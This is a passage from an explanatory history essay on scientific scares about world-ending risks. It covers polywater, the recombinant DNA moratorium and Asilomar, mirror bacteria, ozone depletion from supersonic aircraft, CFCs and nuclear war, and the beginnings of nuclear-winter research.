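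Few people outside the Soviet Union paid attention until June 1969, when the American chemists Ellis Lippincott and Robert Stromberg published an analysis in *Science*. They had measured which wavelengths of infrared light the liquid absorbed, and the pattern matched none of about 100,000 known substances. They proposed that its molecules were linked in hexagons, like a honeycomb, and named it polywater. By the end of July the newspapers were discussing whether it could spread. University of Miami's *Fame and Shame* (2012), a set of lecture slides, reproduces a report that polywater would not dry up the ocean but might shrink it by 40 per cent. (Turning the whole ocean into a liquid 40 per cent denser would shrink it by only 29 per cent.)

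In October Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, warned in *Nature* that if polywater could grow "at the expense of normal water" under any natural conditions, it would turn the Earth into "a reasonable facsimile of Venus". He called it "the most dangerous material on earth" and told scientists to treat it "as the most deadly virus until its safety is established". He wanted proof that it was absolutely safe before anyone produced it commercially, because it would be too late once seeds of it got into the soil.

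Like atmospheric ignition, the process Donahoe described would either not start or kill everyone, since even islanders and submarine crews need liquid water. According to Slate, he thought polywater had already dried out Venus. Planetary scientists now think sunlight broke up the water vapour on Venus and the hydrogen escaped into space.

Many readers already knew the idea from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963), in which a crystal called ice-nine freezes the sea at room temperature. Penny writes that polywater inspired the novel, but hardly anyone in the West had heard of polywater until three years after the novel came out. Rousseau writes in *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992) that, by some accounts, Vonnegut got the idea from the chemist Irving Langmuir. Langmuir also coined the term "pathological science" for the kind of self-deception that Rousseau thinks produced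 polywater.

### Why there was any ordinary water left

Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) reports that Stromberg began getting letters from people who thought he was destroying the world. He and many other scientists thought Donahoe had made a simple mistake. The Earth is full of tiny cracks and pores in which water touches quartz, the same material as some of the tubes. If polywater was more stable than water and could form in such places, it would have done so long ago and spread. *Polywater* (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972), a review for the Canadian government, cites the chemist Joel Hildebrand's version of the argument. Water had been in contact with silica, the main ingredient of glass and quartz, for millions of years, so Hildebrand found it hard to see why any ordinary water was left.

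The physicist Richard Feynman had a similar objection, according to Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp*. Turning water into something more stable would release energy, so an animal could live by drinking water and converting it to polywater, but no animal does this.

Nobody needed to know what was in the tubes to make these arguments. Physicists had needed a calculation to dismiss a self-spreading reaction in the air, but chemists could point out that water in nature had not already turned into polywater. Either polywater was less stable than water and couldn't spread, or it was more stable and something prevented it from forming in nature. Physicists later made the same kind of argument from natural evidence about particle colliders.

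Donahoe might have replied that laboratories can do things nature hasn't. Seeding does happen. In 1998 a new, more stable crystal form of ritonavir, an HIV drug, appeared in the manufacturer's factories and spread so persistently that the company had to withdraw its capsules. But chemists had invented ritonavir only a few years earlier, whereas water had been in contact with rock for billions of years. Polywater was also too easy to make for this reply to work, since it took only a thin tube, damp air and time. Some scientists even thought it already existed in clay and winter wheat, which would have been reassuring, since it hadn't spread.

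The argument from nature was a good reason to think that polywater was harmless, and also to doubt that it existed. Lippincott, who still believed in it, told Time that the danger was slight but that people should handle polywater with care until they knew more. Nobody stopped making it, and the Pentagon's research agency gave a Boston company $75,000 to produce it in quantity.

### What was in the tubes

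Denis Rousseau started studying polywater at the University of Southern California. When he and the physicist Sergio Porto aimed a laser at a sample, it turned to black char, which water can't do. At Bell Laboratories he later found that his samples were up to 60 per cent sodium. Believers in polywater replied that his samples were contaminated but theirs weren't.

Rousseau then tested the infrared pattern that had persuaded many people. He made polywater from heavy water, in which heavier atoms replace the hydrogen. If vibrating hydrogen atoms had produced the pattern, the heavier atoms should have changed it, but it did not change. He also played a hard game of handball, wrung the sweat out of his T-shirt and found that its infrared pattern was very similar to polywater's. He published the comparison in January 1971, and most researchers soon gave up on polywater. Deryagin held out until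 1973, when he admitted that no sample was both pure and anomalous.

Sweat may not explain every polywater sample. According to London South Bank University's review, it is a very unlikely explanation for the original Soviet samples, some of which contained only dissolved silica. Manning and colleagues found mostly silicic acid in their own samples, though Penny notes that quartz doesn't seem soluble enough to have supplied so much silica. But an analysis of 25 of Deryagin's samples did find fatty substances of the kind present in sweat. Different laboratories probably had different impurities, and none of these could turn seawater into polywater.

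Donahoe's letter therefore remained a serious warning for only about fifteen months. He was reasonable to ask for caution with a substance that *Science* had just presented as real. He was much less justified in calling it the most dangerous material on Earth, because he could have thought of the objection about natural cracks and pores himself.

### Berg's postponed experiment

Unlike polywater, recombinant DNA existed, so scientists could not settle the question of its danger by finding impurities in the samples. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, colleagues persuaded him to postpone the experiment because the bacteria might escape and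 harm people outside the laboratory.

Other biologists raised the same worry at a conference in New Hampshire in 1973, and wrote to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences asking for a committee to study it. One attendee, a Dr Ziff, stressed that the risks were still hypothetical and that the body has defences against foreign DNA, according to The Spectator (1973). Berg chaired the committee, which met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 and decided to ask for a moratorium.

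In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories explained that *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new DNA might spread far beyond its first host. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that waiting would mean giving up some worthwhile research.

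Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* compares it with a request a few physicists made in 1939 that colleagues stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Those physicists asked for secrecy and continued their work, whereas Berg's group asked scientists to stop and publicly explained why.

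### The Asilomar conference

In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. Time counts 134 scientists, while the National Library of Medicine counts 150. A few lawyers also came, and the organisers invited twelve journalists.

The conference concluded that most of the work should resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted that such estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted to start with the strictest precautions and adjust them as people learned more. They also thought researchers could make the work many orders of magnitude safer by using weakened bacteria that could hardly live outside a laboratory. They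 said some experiments, such as those with DNA from very dangerous germs, should wait because no existing safeguard was good enough.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these ideas in 1976. Scientists had to follow them to get NIH funding, but the guidelines didn't bind private companies.

Whether an escape would matter depended on *k*, as in a chain reaction, but here *k* is the average number of surviving offspring that each bacterium leaves. If a million bacteria escape and *k* is 0.9, about 27 remain after 100 generations, and soon there are none. If *k* is above one, a single bacterium may be enough to start a growing population. In 1975 nobody had measured *k* for the altered bacteria. Even a low value wouldn't have ruled out the danger, since a dying bacterium might first pass its new DNA to a hardier one.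 The conference therefore also recommended using DNA that couldn't easily move between bacteria.

### An epidemic or the end of the species

Berg and his colleagues did not mention human extinction in the letter or in the Asilomar statement. The most alarming passage in the letter is about new DNA becoming "widely disseminated among human, bacterial, plant, or animal populations with unpredictable effects". The harms they named were cancer, other diseases and infections that antibiotics couldn't cure. Any of these might kill many people, but most cancers develop after people have had children, and humanity had survived bacterial infections long before it had antibiotics.

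In April 1976 the Federation of American Scientists, which physicists had founded after the war to control the consequences of splitting the atom, called the ability to transplant genes "no less far-reaching" (FAS, 1976). But it was comparing how much the two discoveries could change, and the specific danger it described was that someone might accidentally create a biological hazard.

The most eloquent critic was Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University whose measurements helped reveal the structure of DNA. His 1976 letter to *Science*, reprinted in *Heraclitean Fire* (Chargaff, 1978), is far angrier than anything Berg's group wrote. Chargaff thought it was foolish to use a bacterium that lives inside people, and he expected it to escape whatever the precautions. He was most disturbed that nobody could undo the result. People can stop splitting the atom or visiting the Moon, he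 wrote, "but you cannot recall a new form of life".

Chargaff called recombinant DNA research "an irreversible attack on the biosphere" and hinted at a danger worse than deadly infection, without explaining what it was. He came close to describing a threat to the species but didn't say that everyone would die. He asked whether his generation had the right to put "an additional fearful load" on people not yet born, and his prediction that "the future will curse us for it" assumes that humanity will survive. His main objection was that a new organism could be impossible to get rid of, which is a separate matter from how much harm it would do.

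Another biochemist, Liebe Cavalieri, went further that August in the *New York Times Magazine*. He warned that one unnoticed accident could contaminate the whole Earth with a dangerous agent that nobody could eradicate. No other prominent critic came as close to Donahoe's claim about polywater, but Cavalieri's warning had the same weakness because he could not name an organism that would do this. The scientists who called the moratorium, by contrast, were afraid of making people ill, and some later retellings greatly exaggerate their fears.

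### Whether the caution was worth it

By the late 1970s, laboratories had done hundreds of studies with recombinant DNA and found no harm to people or the environment. Experts on infectious disease agreed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not colonize the human gut, and altered bacteria generally competed poorly with ordinary ones. There was also growing evidence that bacteria sometimes swap DNA with distant species in nature. The argument against fearing polywater therefore applied here in part, because some of these combinations, though certainly not all, had already occurred in nature. The NIH gradually relaxed its rules.

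In 2007 Berg said that the scientists had "overestimated the risks" but had no data, so it was sensible to be prudent. In 2015 he said that the committee had really believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though nobody could say zero. AI Impacts quotes both remarks, which don't fit together very well, since people who privately saw little risk can't have overestimated it by much. In their 1974 letter, Berg and his co-signatories wrote of "serious concern". The letter is better evidence of what they thought at the time, because Berg made the 2015 remark from memory forty years later, after everything had gone well.

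His 2007 judgement still seems right. The moratorium delayed some experiments by less than a year, and researchers spent that time working out how to do them more safely. Chargaff was unimpressed by the promised benefits, such as cheap insulin, and saw no hurry. The radical group Science for the People agreed. Its *Gene Implantation* argued that the benefits would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20, which isn't true for someone who dies in between. Human insulin from altered bacteria went on sale in 1982, and vaccines and other drugs followed.

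The stronger criticism was about who had made the decisions. Science for the People complained that the people who wrote the letter were nearly all directors of research laboratories, who had previously told the public only about the rewards of their work. Chargaff wrote that the committees drafting the guidelines consisted almost entirely of advocates of the research, and compared this to asking the FBI for guidelines on how to conduct bombings properly. He wanted Congress to set up an authority representing the whole population. Percy Bridgman had raised much the same problem before the Bikini tests.

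Self-regulation also narrowed the discussion. Asilomar's organisers kept to laboratory safety and deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. This helped the participants agree within a few days, but many people cared most about the excluded questions, which better containment did not address. Time reported that protesters at a National Academy forum in 1977 chanted "We shall not be cloned" and unrolled a banner quoting Hitler on creating the perfect race.

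The public had some say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments for several months while a board of residents, none of them biologists working in the field, studied the matter. The board decided to let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Its conclusion was close to that of the scientists, which suggests that the scientists could have involved outsiders much earlier without losing the research.

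### The 2025 anniversary and mirror bacteria

In February 2025 several hundred people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. They included many more ethicists, social scientists and security experts than in 1975, and they discussed biological weapons and other subjects that the first conference had avoided. Around the anniversary, admirers held up the scientists' decision to pause before anyone was hurt as an example to copy, while critics thought the original meeting had taught researchers to treat every public worry as a problem of containment. Both descriptions are fair. The pause would also be harder to repeat today, because far more laboratories and companies do this kind of work than in 1974.

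The participants also discussed mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same hand for each type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite hand. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. The scientists thought immune systems might largely fail to recognise the bacteria, and could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

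This claim is much more serious than the one Berg's committee made, though it still doesn't say that everyone would die. A disease that spread through the environment and also killed crops and livestock would be hard to escape. The warning also came much earlier in the technology's development, when the authors thought a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade to build. They may be wrong about how well one would survive outside a laboratory, and some chemists worry that the alarm will discourage useful work on individual mirror molecules, which the 38 authors did not want to stop. But Hildebrand's answer to the fear of polywater doesn't work here, because as far as anyone knows, nature has never made a mirror bacterium.

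## Supersonic aircraft, spray cans and the ozone layer

Broecker had shown that the air holds far too much oxygen for people to use up, even if DDT stopped plankton from producing more. Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two, is much scarcer. If all of it were brought down to sea level, it would form a layer about 3 millimetres thick. Most of it is in the stratosphere, the stable layer of air that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. Between 1970 and 1975, scientists found that aircraft exhaust, spray-can gases and nuclear explosions might each destroy a large part of the ozone.

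### How a catalyst destroys ozone

Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage eyes, skin and plants. The share of this light that gets through falls steeply as the amount of ozone rises:

share getting through = e^(−σN)

where N is the number of ozone molecules above each square centimetre of ground (about 8 × 10¹⁸) and σ is the target area that each molecule presents to the light. At a wavelength of 300 nanometres (nm), σ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ square centimetres, so about 4 per cent gets through. With half the ozone, 20 per cent would. Rowland (2006) places the band that matters most to living things, called UV-B, between 290 and 320 nm. Ozone blocks the longer wavelengths in this band less completely, so halving it would roughly double the radiation that causes sunburn.

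Sunlight also makes ozone. Wavelengths below 242 nm split ordinary oxygen molecules (O₂) into single atoms, and each atom then joins another molecule to form ozone (O₃). An ozone molecule disappears for good when it meets a single oxygen atom:

O + O₃ → 2 O₂

This reaction is slow, but a *catalyst*, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, can do the same job faster. Nitric oxide (NO) does it in two steps:

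NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The nitric oxide comes back at the end, ready to start again. Sunlight sometimes interrupts the cycle by splitting the nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) and giving back the oxygen atom, in which case no ozone is lost. Chlorine atoms (Cl) go through a similar cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to a Columbia University lecture slide. The cycle ends when the chlorine forms a less reactive compound, such as hydrogen chloride, which drifts down to where rain can wash it out.

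Chlorine's destruction of ozone differs from the chain reactions that frightened the physicists because it doesn't increase the number of chlorine atoms. A leak of chlorine therefore can't spread through the ozone layer by itself, and serious damage requires people to keep adding more.

### Crutzen's missing reaction

In 1970 the Dutch meteorologist Paul Crutzen, then at Oxford, was trying to explain why the stratosphere doesn't contain more ozone. Ozone's direct reaction with oxygen atoms was too slow to explain this, and catalysts derived from water didn't match the measurements between 30 and 35 kilometres. In *The influence of nitrogen oxides on the atmospheric ozone content*, Crutzen (1970) argued that nitrogen oxides were probably the missing factor. He thought they might come from nitrous oxide, a gas that soil microbes give off. By his estimates they dominated the destruction of ozone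 between about 25 and 40 kilometres, and at 35 kilometres they destroyed nearly 60 times as much as the direct reaction.

Crutzen had few measurements, so he called for more and claimed only a "distinct possibility". He didn't mention aircraft. But if a few parts of nitrogen oxides per billion parts of air already controlled the amount of ozone, a new source of these gases could change that amount greatly.

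### Johnston's 500 aircraft

The American government was paying for most of the development of a supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner that would cruise in the stratosphere at more than twice the speed of sound. In the summer of 1970 a study group sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how a fleet of SSTs would affect the atmosphere. The group expected the exhaust to add 7 to 70 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides to the stratosphere, but decided that these "may be neglected" because water vapour would matter more.

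Harold Johnston, a Berkeley chemist who had studied reactions between ozone and nitrogen oxides since the 1940s, knew that this was wrong. Johnston (1971), in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, used the government's forecast of 500 SSTs by 1985, each spending seven hours a day in the stratosphere. He assumed that nitrogen oxides would build up for about two years at the cruising height of 20 kilometres before mixing carried them away. The engine makers expected the exhaust to contain 1,000 parts per million of nitric oxide. Johnston reduced this to 350, which gives about 950,000 tonnes a year for the fleet.

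He then calculated how much ozone would remain once production and destruction balanced again. If the exhaust stayed in a layer 1 kilometre thick, the world would lose only about 3 per cent of its ozone, but if it spread through 10 kilometres or more, the loss would be 20 to 25 per cent. Over busy routes such as the North Atlantic, where he assumed ten times as much exhaust, about half the ozone would be destroyed.

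Johnston concluded that the ozone shield would shrink "by a large amount, about a factor of two". That is closer to his figure for the busiest routes than to his worldwide average, but people who repeated it seldom made the distinction. In a profile for the foundation that honours National Medal of Science winners, Brida wrongly writes that Johnston suggested SSTs could "annihilate the ozone layer".

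He was more careful about the effects on living things, and didn't predict any human deaths or extinction. He described the light that ozone blocks as "blinding and lethal", but said that its effects on the body were quite outside his field. He cited experiments on eye damage in rabbits and an experiment in which lamps emitting light between 280 and 315 nm soon killed plants from sea level but not plants from the Alps. He asked biologists to work out the effects on plants, animals and people if ozone fell by various amounts, up to a tenfold reduction.

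### The objections, and the vote in Congress

Johnston first made his case at a government meeting in Boulder, Colorado, on 18 and 19 March 1971. Another chemist there had also calculated a large effect, but several atmospheric scientists were unconvinced. Their best argument was that calculations based only on sunlight and chemistry might well be wrong about future ozone, since they were wrong about its present distribution. Those calculations put the most ozone over the equator, but measurements find the least there because winds carry it towards the poles. Johnston replied that nitrogen oxides destroyed ozone under every condition found in the stratosphere, so winds would only move "a serious problem from one place to another".

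That was a good answer about the direction of the change but not about its size, as Johnston admitted. He also listed other ways he might be wrong. Nitrogen dioxide might turn into harmless nitric acid faster than expected. The engines might also be cleaner than he assumed, since experts he consulted gave figures from 50 to 1,600 parts per million. He wrote that he wanted to show that nobody could ignore nitrogen oxides, not to predict a precise loss.

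Other critics looked for evidence in the bomb tests. A nuclear fireball makes about 5,000 tonnes of nitric oxide per megaton, so the tests of 1961 and 1962, which totalled more than 250 megatons, had produced more than Johnston's whole fleet would in a year. In 1973 British scientists reported that the ozone records showed no clear drop afterwards. Johnston and two colleagues answered that the tests should have lowered ozone by only a few per cent for a year or two, which natural variation could easily hide. The test results made it unlikely that the damage would be catastrophically worse than Johnston had calculated, but the tests were too brief to show how an airline fleet flying every day would affect ozone.

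Congress had already stopped the American SST by the time Johnston's report appeared in June 1971. The House of Representatives voted against further money on 18 March, the day the Boulder meeting opened, and the Senate followed six days later. At the hearings, the physicist James McDonald had testified that water vapour from the exhaust would thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers, and a congressman made fun of his interest in flying saucers. But most opponents were worried about the cost, the sonic booms, the noise around airports and the likelihood that airlines would lose money on the aircraft.

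### How the estimate changed sign

Johnston's work and lobbying helped persuade the government to pay for a proper investigation, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which ran from 1972 to 1975. It concluded that the 30 or so supersonic airliners that Europe and the Soviet Union then planned would have no detectable effect, but that a fleet of several hundred larger ones could cut ozone by more than 10 per cent unless the engines became much cleaner. The summary emphasised the small fleet, and many newspapers reported that the study had cleared the SST.

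In 1977 two researchers in Boulder measured how fast nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from HO₂, a reactive molecule formed from water vapour, and found the reaction far faster than anyone had assumed. It produces nitrogen dioxide without using up ozone. Sunlight then splits the nitrogen dioxide, and the freed oxygen atom forms new ozone, as happens in city smog. In the lower stratosphere, nitrogen oxides now seemed to make about as much ozone as they destroyed. In a 1978 assessment for NASA, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues found that 100 SSTs would slightly increase ozone.

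Further measurements reversed the result again. By 1989 models predicted large ozone losses from aircraft with ordinary engines. In the 1990s scientists added to the models reactions on tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which turn nitrogen oxides into nitric acid, much as Johnston had thought possible.

| Estimate | Aircraft | Change in the world's ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston, 1971 | 500 at 20 km | Loss of 20 to 25 per cent |
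| Government study, 1975 | Several hundred | Loss of more than 10 per cent |
| Poppoff and colleagues, 1978 | 100 at 20 km | Gain of 0.03 to 0.12 per cent |
| Models of 1989 | 500 at 22 km, with 1988 engines | Loss of about 20 per cent |
| NASA assessment, 1999 | 500, with much cleaner engines | Loss of less than 1 per cent |

The rows describe different fleets and engines, so they don't form a simple trend. They show that an error in one reaction can give a calculation the wrong sign, even when the other reactions are well measured. Nobody tested the prediction, because airlines flew only 14 Concordes. Johnston was right about his main concern, that nitrogen oxides couldn't be neglected.

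### Molina and Rowland

Refrigerators once used gases that could burn or poison people. The *chlorofluorocarbons*, or CFCs, that replaced them from the 1930s did neither. CFCs were also ideal for pushing paint and deodorant out of a can, and by 1968 people were buying 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where all this gas went. They published their answer in *Nature* on 28 June. CFCs don't react with anything in the lower air or dissolve much in rain, so they had accumulated. The air already held about five years' worth of world production. Molina and Rowland found only one way for CFCs to leave the lower air, which was to rise. At 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and frees their chlorine.

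Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had recently described the chlorine cycle, and Molina and Rowland had now identified a very large source of chlorine for it. The world produced about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1972. Molina and Rowland calculated that even if production stopped growing, the amount in the air would rise to 10 to 30 times its 1974 level. These CFCs would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as the number of nitric oxide molecules that natural sources supplied to the ozone layer, and the crucial step of the chlorine cycle runs about six times as fast as that of the nitric oxide cycle.

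Their most worrying finding was that a CFC molecule would last between 40 and 150 years. Even if production stopped as soon as anyone saw ozone falling, the loss would keep getting worse for a while, and recovery would take decades. Waiting for proof was therefore more dangerous than with SSTs, where a government could have grounded the fleet and expected the exhaust to clear in a few years.

Molina and Rowland wrote in the paper that the atmosphere could absorb only a limited amount of chlorine, and that production at the time probably exceeded the limit. They didn't give a percentage for the ozone loss.

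### Industry's replies

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, answered that the theory was unproven and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Both statements were true in 1974. The company promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. Manufacturers also argued that volcanoes put out far more chlorine than spray cans did, but most volcanic chlorine dissolves in water and rains out before it reaches the stratosphere.

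The changing estimates helped the industry more than its own arguments did. In 1976 Rowland himself reported that chlorine nitrate would temporarily hold some of the chlorine, which reduced the expected ozone loss. The National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16 per cent in 1979 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but by the early 1980s production for other uses was growing and the danger seemed to be shrinking.

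### The ozone hole and the treaty

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, a loss unlike anything models had predicted.

Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units (DU), and 100 DU equals a layer of ozone one millimetre thick. The ozone "hole" is the area below 220 DU, though some ozone always remains there. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), nobody had observed less than 220 DU before 1979. The lowest value over Antarctica was 194 DU in 1979, 154 in 1983, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

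Molina and Rowland had warned in 1974 that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and that almost nothing was known about chlorine on solid particles. Reactions on particles turned out to be important in the Antarctic winter, when a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Compounds that hold chlorine in a form harmless to ozone, including Rowland's chlorine nitrate, react on the surface of the cloud particles and release the chlorine. When the Sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys most of the ozone at cloud height within weeks. The models of 1984 underestimated the ozone loss because they were built on the assumption that the chlorine would stay in those compounds.

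Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it only required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators acted on strong suspicion rather than proof, because aircraft were still flying through the ozone hole that month to collect the measurements that firmly linked it to chlorine. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. By then companies had substitutes to sell, which made the decision much easier than it would have been in 1974. Crutzen, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995.

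### The world avoided

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues used a computer to model a world without the treaty, in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the model, the world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Ozone over the tropics collapsed in the 2050s, because the lower stratosphere there had become cold enough for the reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica. The radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in northern summers, and fair-skinned people in a city such as Washington would have burned in about five minutes.

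In 2021 Paul Young of Lancaster University and colleagues added the effect on plants. Stunted vegetation would have taken up much less carbon dioxide, and CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Together, these effects would have made the world about 2.5°C warmer by 2100, on top of warming from other causes.

This would have been a disaster, with a huge number of skin cancers, widespread blindness from cataracts and poorer harvests in a hotter world, but extinction seems unlikely. A roof, a hat or a pane of ordinary glass stops most UV-B, and people could work early and late in the day. Food is the more serious problem. Nobody has tested the world's crops for years under a third of the present ozone, so large famines are possible. But Young's plants grew less rather than dying out, and survivors could grow resistant varieties or use greenhouses.

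The models also assume that people would have kept buying more CFCs for decades, even as sunburn got worse. This assumption is useful for measuring what the treaty achieved, but it isn't a forecast. People would surely have stopped at some point, though they would still have lived with the damage for much of a century because CFCs last so long.

### Recovery

The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty that every country has ratified. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. In 2022 they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed the same, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.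 The next assessment already has an executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong polar vortex explains most of the difference. Newman estimated that the 2026 hole, which reached 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the levels of ozone-depleting chemicals present in 2000 (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

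The 2022 dates may be a little optimistic. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are delaying the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay from such leaks and falling space debris at up to a decade.

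### Bombs and the 1975 Academy report

The nuclear fireballs that critics had used to test Johnston's theory were also a danger themselves. A nuclear explosion heats air so much that its nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide, and the air then cools too fast for all of it to break up again. The cloud from a bomb of a megaton or more carries the remaining nitric oxide into the stratosphere. A war with 10,000 megatons of explosions would produce about 50 million tonnes of the gas, as much as Johnston's 500 aircraft would in half a century.

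*Long-Term Worldwide Effects of Multiple Nuclear-Weapons Detonations* (1975), the National Academy of Sciences study that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency used for its account of fallout, also estimated that a nuclear war would reduce ozone by 30 to 70 per cent in the northern hemisphere and 20 to 40 per cent in the southern. More than half of the loss would be recovered within two to four years, but until then people far from any explosion would face severe sunburn and damage to their crops. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto had not mentioned this threat to everyone on Earth, which for distant countries was probably worse than the fallout.

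The Academy nevertheless judged that humanity would survive. Its president, Philip Handler, emphasised this in his covering letter, and some scientists feared that generals would read it as permission to fight such a war. The judgement was reasonable about ozone, since a loss of this size would last years rather than decades and was no worse than the loss in later models of a world full of CFCs. But the committee had left out the war's social and economic effects, such as the end of trade in food and fertiliser, which might kill more people in distant countries than the ultraviolet light would.

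The estimate of ozone loss soon shrank because both superpowers were replacing their largest bombs with larger numbers of smaller warheads, whose clouds mostly stay below the thickest part of the ozone layer. The committee had also considered the dust from the explosions, but not the smoke from burning cities and forests, which Crutzen and a colleague first calculated in 1982.

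## Nuclear winter

Smoke from a nuclear war turned out to be a more plausible cause of death worldwide than fallout or ultraviolet light. If the smoke rises high enough, it can spread over both hemispheres and stay up for years. It would kill mainly by causing hunger, which could reach countries that no bomb had hit. Since 1983, most scientists who have thought that a nuclear war might end humanity have had this mechanism in mind.

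### From an asteroid to burning forests

In June 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, who had worked on the atomic bomb and watched the attack on Hiroshima from an aircraft, published a theory in *Science* of how the dinosaurs died out. His co-authors were his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel. They had found that a thin layer of Italian clay, as old as the last dinosaurs, held about 30 times as much iridium as the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to keep the planet dark for several years. Plants would have stopped growing, and most of the animals that died would have starved far from the impact.

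A National Academies report from the 1980s traces the idea that a nuclear war might cool the Earth partly to this theory and partly to a 1982 paper by Crutzen and the chemist John Birks. The editors of *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, had asked Crutzen to write about the atmosphere for a special issue on nuclear war. According to Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988), a study of science and politics in the debate, the two men started with ozone. At the time, the journalist Jonathan Schell was telling a wide public that ozone loss could end human life. After finding that the smaller warheads then in service would do ozone little harm, Crutzen and Birks happened to think about smoke.

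Crutzen and Birks estimated that a war would burn cities, at least 1.5 billion tonnes of stored fuel, and an area of forest as large as Denmark, Norway and Sweden combined. The smoke would cause what they called "twilight at noon" for weeks. If the war came during the growing season, farming in the northern hemisphere would be nearly impossible. They did not calculate how much the temperature would fall.

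### How burning cities could cause a famine

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, divides nuclear winter into stages that end with the effects on climate. Adding the effects on food brings the total to seven.

1. Bombs start fires. A 400-kiloton warhead exploding in the air can burn up to 300 to 500 square kilometres, according to Turco, Toon and colleagues, in *Climate and Smoke*, a paper from 1990.
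2. The fires make soot, the black part of smoke, which consists mostly of carbon. Burning wood turns about 1 per cent of its weight into soot, and oil and plastics produce several times as much.
3. The soot rises. In a firestorm, wind blows in from all sides and hot air rushes up through the middle, carrying soot 10 kilometres up or higher. (Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not.) Rain washes some of the soot out. Sunlight then warms the black particles, and the warmed air carries them up into the stratosphere, above the rain.
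4. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight.
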